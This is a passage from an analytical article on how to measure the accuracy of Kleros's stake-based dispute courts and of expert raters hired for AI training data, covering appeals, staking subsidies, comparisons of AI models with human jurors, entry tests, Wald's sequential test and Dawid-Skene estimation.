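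The proposal would create a parallel court with the same policy but hidden votes. Token holders approved it, but Kleros reported in May 2026 that an incorrect setting had blocked the transaction and that it was drafting a new proposal. Comparing the two courts could show whether visible votes change rulings, especially if software assigned each new dispute to one of them at random. Someone would still have to judge a sample of the cases by other means to learn which court was right more often.

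A low reversal rate on appeal can mislead in the same way, since appeal jurors who copy the first panel never reverse it. The reversal rate would be informative if the operator sent a random sample of rulings to new panels that couldn't see the original votes. In the chemistry example, seven independent experts would reverse 7% of the rulings made by three experts, while seven bluffers would reverse 48% of those made by three bluffers. Even this test would miss a mistake that both panels shared.

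### What total stake measures

Kleros has paid people to stake since 2021. According to monthly reports in Kleros' *KIP-66*, the staked share of its tokens rose from 16.16% in 2021 to 36.66% in December 2025. In late 2025, the estimated return was 26% a year on the Ethereum blockchain and 28% on Gnosis, so people had a good reason to stake whether or not they could judge disputes.

One participant asked for evidence that rewards above about 10% made a meaningful difference. Someone replied by pointing to the rise since 2021, but the monthly figures are less clear. Between May and September 2025, monthly rewards grew from 4.1 million tokens to 6.6 million, while the staked share rose from 31.2% to 31.5%. In October the share jumped to 35.7%, though rewards barely changed.

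A subsidy like this can also keep bluffers in the pool. At 27% a year, someone who stakes $1,000 receives $270, as long as the token holds its price. A bluffer who loses $3.50 per case on average could sit on 77 cases a year before his losses used up the subsidy. Kleros pays for more stake because it makes a court more expensive to capture, but the amount staked doesn't measure how well the stakers can judge a case.

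### The Kleros record

Ast and colleagues put the total at more than 1,500 disputes in 2023. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman (2023), in *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*, counted fewer than 50 at the similar Aragon Court. Later figures cover only parts of the system. Kleros (2025) reported the hundredth case on the beta version of its new court that September, and the other recent counts come from its annual update for 2026.

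| Where the disputes arose | Number |
|---|---|
| Curation Court | 508, of which 235 in 2025 |
| Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange | nearly 120 |
| Kleros 2.0 beta | 100 by September 2025 |
| Consumer protection office in Junín, Argentina | nearly 15 |
| Pilot with the courts of Mendoza, Argentina | 3 |

These numbers show that people use the court. The update also reports high customer satisfaction at Lemon, but it doesn't give the number of active jurors, how concentrated their stakes are, or how often parties appeal and win. It does report that 34% of the tokens staked on Gnosis are in the Curation Court. The most recent juror count cited earlier, 779, dates from 2022. An outsider could calculate the missing figures because stakes, votes and appeals are recorded on public blockchains, but linking accounts to people would be harder, as the argument over case 1170 showed.

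The blockchain doesn't record whether the rulings were right. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, shows why a user needs to know. In this contract, a buyer and a seller who disagree each bet that they can convince an arbiter. If x is the price, γ is the arbiter's error rate and λ is the bet, honesty pays for both sides only when

xγ ÷ (1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ) ÷ γ.

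A bet can satisfy this only if the arbiter is right more than half the time. For a $100 purchase, any bet from about $18 to $567 works if the arbiter errs in 15% of cases. At an error rate of 45%, the range narrows to between $82 and $122. If the bet equals the price, a party who cheats gives up at least $70 with the more accurate arbiter but may give up only $10 with the less accurate one.

Schwartzbach noted in 2020 that there was no empirical study of how often Kleros errs. None seems to have appeared since, so nobody can say with confidence which of these arbiters Kleros resembles.

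Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, give the most recent academic assessment of who takes part. They write that jurors are often motivated mainly by money, that some treat the work as a source of yield, and that people who can afford larger stakes frequently dominate the juror pools. These claims are all plausible, and the staking subsidy makes the claim about yield more so. But their section on participation contains no dataset or figures and relies on earlier articles. They also describe votes as confidential during deliberation, which was not true of the busiest court in 2025. Their account is still useful for deciding what to measure.

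### When AI models decide the same cases

In July 2026, Wolters Kluwer published *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, in which three people from Kleros, including its founder and its research director, compared Kleros jurors with AI models. They used 99 disputes between Lemon and its customers, over matters such as failed transfers and unauthorised withdrawals, that randomly drawn jurors had already decided. The article doesn't identify the court within Kleros. The models received the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors.

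OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The article says Claude's total is closer to the jurors', but doesn't give the jurors' total or the number of cases in which each model agreed with them.

The totals alone are weak evidence of agreement, because two judges can side with the same number of customers but choose different ones. Suppose the jurors also ruled for 14 customers, but none of the 14 whom Opus chose. Opus and the jurors would then agree on only 71 cases, while a program that always ruled for Lemon would agree with the jurors on 85.

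The article reports that two versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, reached the same decision in 88 cases, or 89%. In ten of the other 11, Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer and Opus 4.8 ruled for Lemon. The remaining case went the other way, so Opus 4.8 ruled for only five customers in total. Because both versions nearly always ruled for Lemon, they would have agreed on about 81 cases even if each had picked the same number of winning customers at random. Of the 15 cases where at least one version ruled for the customer, both did so in only four.

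One of the changed rulings concerned a payment of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022. Lemon had no authentication evidence linking the charge to the customer. Under the older version, that was a strong sign of fraud, while under the newer one, a weak defence didn't relieve the customer of the burden of proof. The court's policy has to specify who must prove what before anyone can say which version was more accurate.

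If the policy does settle it, an evaluator learns more from disagreement than from agreement. Only two rulings are possible, so one version must be wrong whenever the two disagree. They disagreed in 11 cases, so they made at least 11 mistakes between them. In the 88 cases where they agreed, the number of mistakes is unknown, because both versions could have been right or both wrong each time.

Research on simulated juries shows why agreement between jurors and AI models is hard to interpret. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study of sexual assault cases in which models were more consistent than people and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. In two other cases, according to Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case*, Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) found that AI predictions differed widely from human decisions, from one another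 and between runs of the same model. So a model could match human jurors because both are right or because both are biased, and a mismatch doesn't show which was wrong.

People from Kleros suggest using panels of several models, perhaps dozens, to average out the models' biases. But the nine models Kohli tested were together worth only 2.2 independent votes, so a large panel may help less than its size suggests.

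### What a small outside test could show

A better standard would be the verdict of someone with the right expertise who hasn't seen the jurors' votes. Kleros has come close to such a test in Mendoza. Under Suprema Corte de Justicia de Mendoza's *Convenio Marco de Colaboración y Asistencia* (2024), judges don't have to adopt or even assess the jurors' advisory opinions. CriptoTendencias' *Kleros una herramienta digital para juicios por jurados* reports that a judge, María Fernanda Díaz, ran simulated cases through Kleros, including an accident and a credit card dispute. The report says the results would help determine how far the courts could use Kleros, but gives no measure of accuracy.

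The pilot could have provided one if the judge had written down her own ruling in each case before seeing the jurors'. Three cases would be too few, because a panel of bluffers that is right 57% of the time would get all three right about 19% of the time. But 15 cases, about as many as Kleros resolved in Junín, would be enough to distinguish panels made up entirely of experts from panels made up entirely of bluffers. Suppose the judge is always right and the court passes if it matches her in at least 12 of the 15 cases. Panels of three experts would then fail about 1% of the time, and panels of three bluffers would pass about 6% of the time.

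A test of that size can't distinguish a good court from a slightly better one, and the judge would make some mistakes too. Still, it would take her only a few days and would provide more evidence about accuracy than 1,500 closed cases do. An AI company could do the same by having a trusted chemist rate a random sample of items. The sample should include items whose ratings nobody disputed, since those ratings may contain mistakes no challenger noticed.

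Planted cases are cheaper to repeat because the buyer pays for the right answer only once. If raters can't recognise them, the buyer can keep their difficulty the same every month and see whether accuracy changes. If the difficulty varied, accuracy could improve just because the work got easier.

A buyer of ratings who has no right answers to check them against can still look for particular faults. Kwan, Yang and Zhang studied volunteers who judge disputes between buyers and sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely to vote for the seller than jurors who were buyers. The bias was stronger in close cases and fell by 95% as a juror's experience rose from none to the median level. A laboratory could check in the same way whether raters connected to one developer favour its model. Finding no such bias wouldn't show that the raters were skilled,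 because raters who chose at random wouldn't be biased either.

### Whether the stake did the selecting

An accurate pool of raters doesn't prove that stakes select experts. The raters may have learned on the job, or the company may have recruited better people to begin with. The cleanest test is to give all applicants questions with known answers first, then offer a random half a contract with a stake and the rest ordinary pay. The buyer then knows the skill of those who accept each contract and those who refuse it.

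The refusals matter because a stake can raise a pool's average accuracy while driving away most of the experts. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 20 are experts and 80 are bluffers. If everyone joined, their average accuracy would be 61%. If only 30% of the experts and 10% of the bluffers accepted the stake, the pool would contain six experts and eight bluffers, with an average accuracy of 68%. An operator could report the seven-point gain as a success, but the buyer would have lost 14 of the 20 experts and would still have more bluffers than experts.

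The buyer can compare the people who leave with those who stay. If half the bluffers leave and all the experts stay, those who leave will be right 55% of the time and those who stay 65%. To detect that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the buyer needs about 500 answers from each group to questions whose correct answers are known. Comparing the whole pool's accuracy before and after the departures would require about 3,100 such answers each time, because accuracy rises by only four percentage points.

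The buyer should also check whether raters who staked more when they joined are more accurate. Later stakes are misleading because successful raters have more money to stake, so large stakes could be a result of skill. Comparing people with similar wealth would also help. Kleros hasn't published this comparison for its jurors, and Sapien and Reppo made their claims without one.

### Entry tests and credentials

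A buyer who has the answers needed for these comparisons can use them to choose raters directly, with an entry test. The earlier figures for telling the chemistry expert from the bluffer also apply here. The test needs 22 questions and a pass mark of about 16 if the answer key is perfect, or about 180 questions if the key is 70% reliable.

The test can be shorter if it stops as soon as the result is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this in the 1940s. Each answer adds to a running score according to how much likelier it is to come from an expert than from a bluffer:

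- right answer: log(0.85 ÷ 0.55) = +0.44
- wrong answer: log(0.15 ÷ 0.45) = −1.10

The applicant passes when the score reaches 2.94, which is log(0.95 ÷ 0.05), and fails when it falls to −2.94. Someone who gets the first seven questions right passes immediately, and someone who gets the first three wrong fails. The average applicant needs roughly 13 questions instead of 22.

Fixed-length tests are simpler to budget for. If the buyer pays the usual $10 for each of the 22 questions, testing 100 applicants costs $22,000. If 20 of them are experts, about 19 experts and four bluffers pass, so each expert costs about $1,160 to find. A stake costs the buyer nothing up front, but a test doesn't keep away experts who have no savings or are afraid of losing money.

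Requiring credentials can reduce the cost per expert. Suppose 90% of the experts and 10% of the bluffers have a chemistry degree. If only people with degrees may apply, the buyer tests 26 people instead of 100, and each expert costs about $335. Almost everyone who passes the test is an expert. The buyer loses the two experts without degrees, who might be self-taught or unable to get their qualifications recognised, and must check that the applicants' degrees are real.

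Selecting on degrees alone would give a pool of 18 experts and eight bluffers. A degree shows what someone once knew about a broad subject, whereas a test can use questions like the actual work. But applicants can share the test questions, ask an AI model for answers, or pay somebody to sit the test for them. A test also shows only that a rater can do the work, so the buyer needs continuing checks, such as the golden questions described earlier, to make sure she keeps doing it carefully.

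### Estimating skill from overlapping ratings

When several people rate the same items, the buyer can estimate each person's skill without an answer key or a stake. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who wanted to estimate clinicians' error rates when a patient's true condition was unknown.

Three raters are enough to see how it works. Suppose they judge many pairs of answers and make their mistakes independently. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74.5% of items, and each agrees with rater 3 on 53.5%. Subtracting disagreements from agreements gives 0.49 for the first pair and 0.07 for the other two. If a₁ is the accuracy of rater 1, and so on, each of these figures equals a product such as (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). Combining them isolates one rater:

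(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.49 × 0.07 ÷ 0.07 = 0.49.

So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.7, and rater 1 is right 85% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for rater 2 and 55% for rater 3. The buyer has identified two experts and a bluffer without knowing any right answers. The agreement rates would be the same if all three raters reversed their verdicts, so the buyer has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full method handles any number of raters and options, and lets a rater be better at recognising one kind of answer than another:

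1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third step gives more weight to skilled raters' votes. With two options, the vote of a rater with accuracy a has a weight of log(a ÷ (1 − a)), which is 1.73 for the expert and 0.20 for a bluffer. The expert can therefore outvote eight bluffers. On a panel of the expert and two bluffers, a majority vote is right 72% of the time, while the weighted vote is right 85% of the time because it always matches the expert's vote.

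The method fails when raters share a mistake, much as correlated agreement did. Suppose two of the three raters always pick the longer answer, which is right 70% of the time, and the third is the expert. The first two always agree, and the expert agrees with them on 64% of items. The formula then scores the first two as 100% accurate and the expert as 64% accurate. More ratings from the same people would make the buyer more confident in the wrong result.

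Later methods drop some of the original assumptions. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, also estimates how difficult each item is, so a rater gets less credit for agreeing on easy ones. CROWDLAB, which Hui Wen Goh, Ulyana Tkachenko and Jonas Mueller introduced in 2022, adds a trained classifier's predictions to the human labels, which helps when only one or two people have rated an item. But if raters wrongly prefer long answers, a classifier that has learned the same preference would reinforce their mistake. With either method, a few known-answer questions in which the shorter answer is better would expose the problem.

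All of these methods require the buyer to pay for overlapping ratings and make sure each account stays with one person. Stake-based courts already pay several people to judge each case, so they could run the calculation on their past votes at almost no cost and compare the results with jurors' coherence scores.

### How vetting fails at labelling companies

Companies that supply expert raters commonly check some combination of CVs, identity documents and test results, and some use AI to interview applicants. These checks don't always work. In 2025, journalists reported that unqualified contractors had worked on projects at Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling companies. They also described a trade in which people who have passed the checks rent their accounts to others, who then do the work.

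A stake might have deterred some of the unqualified contractors, provided the company could recognise bad work. The next table shows how much money a bluffer would leave with on average if the company checked every rating perfectly and removed him after 22 ratings.

| Terms | Bluffer's result |
|---|---|
| $10 for every rating | gains $220 |
| $10 for each upheld rating | gains $121 |
| $10 for each upheld rating, with a $20 stake on each | loses $77 |

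Under the first two arrangements, he profits each time he gets in, so he has a reason to try again under another name. The stake discourages him from starting, which is an advantage over simply dismissing people, especially when new accounts are easy to create.

It disappears if the reviewers are unqualified too. Suppose another bluffer, who is right 55% of the time, reviews each rating. Settlement would uphold 53.5% of the expert's work and 50.5% of the bluffer's. By the formula for the lowest workable fee, the company would have to pay more than $49.50 per rating for any stake to keep the expert and repel the bluffer. The company should spend its money on qualified reviewers first.

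When a rater rents someone else's account, the effect of a stake depends on whose money is at risk. An owner who posted the stake has a reason to rent only to someone competent, or to ask for a deposit that covers the owner's possible losses. A bluffer who has to cover those losses will usually stay away. But a skilled chemist who rents because the company doesn't hire in her country would gladly post a stake. Her ratings may be excellent, though the company still doesn't know who is seeing its confidential data. Only identity checks during the work, such as an occasional video call, would reveal the switch.

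Continuing tests can catch an incompetent renter without requiring a stake, but they take time. If one rating in ten has a known answer and the company applies Wald's method from the day the account changes hands, a bluffer will complete roughly 120 ratings before he fails. The company won't know which day that is, so it would have to restart the score regularly, which could add to the delay.

A company could also attach the stake to the entry test instead of to each rating. Suppose passing leads to 100 ratings at a flat $10, or $1,000 in total. A bluffer passes one time in 20, so an attempt earns him $50 on average. If applicants put down a deposit of more than $53 and lose it when they fail, he can expect to lose money by trying. An expert fails one time in 20, so a $53 deposit costs her less than $3 on average. The company needs reliable answers to only 22 questions, whereas a stake on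 every rating requires a reliable way to determine whether each rating is correct. A bluffer could still pay a chemist to take the test, so the company would have to check that the person who passed is the one doing the ratings.
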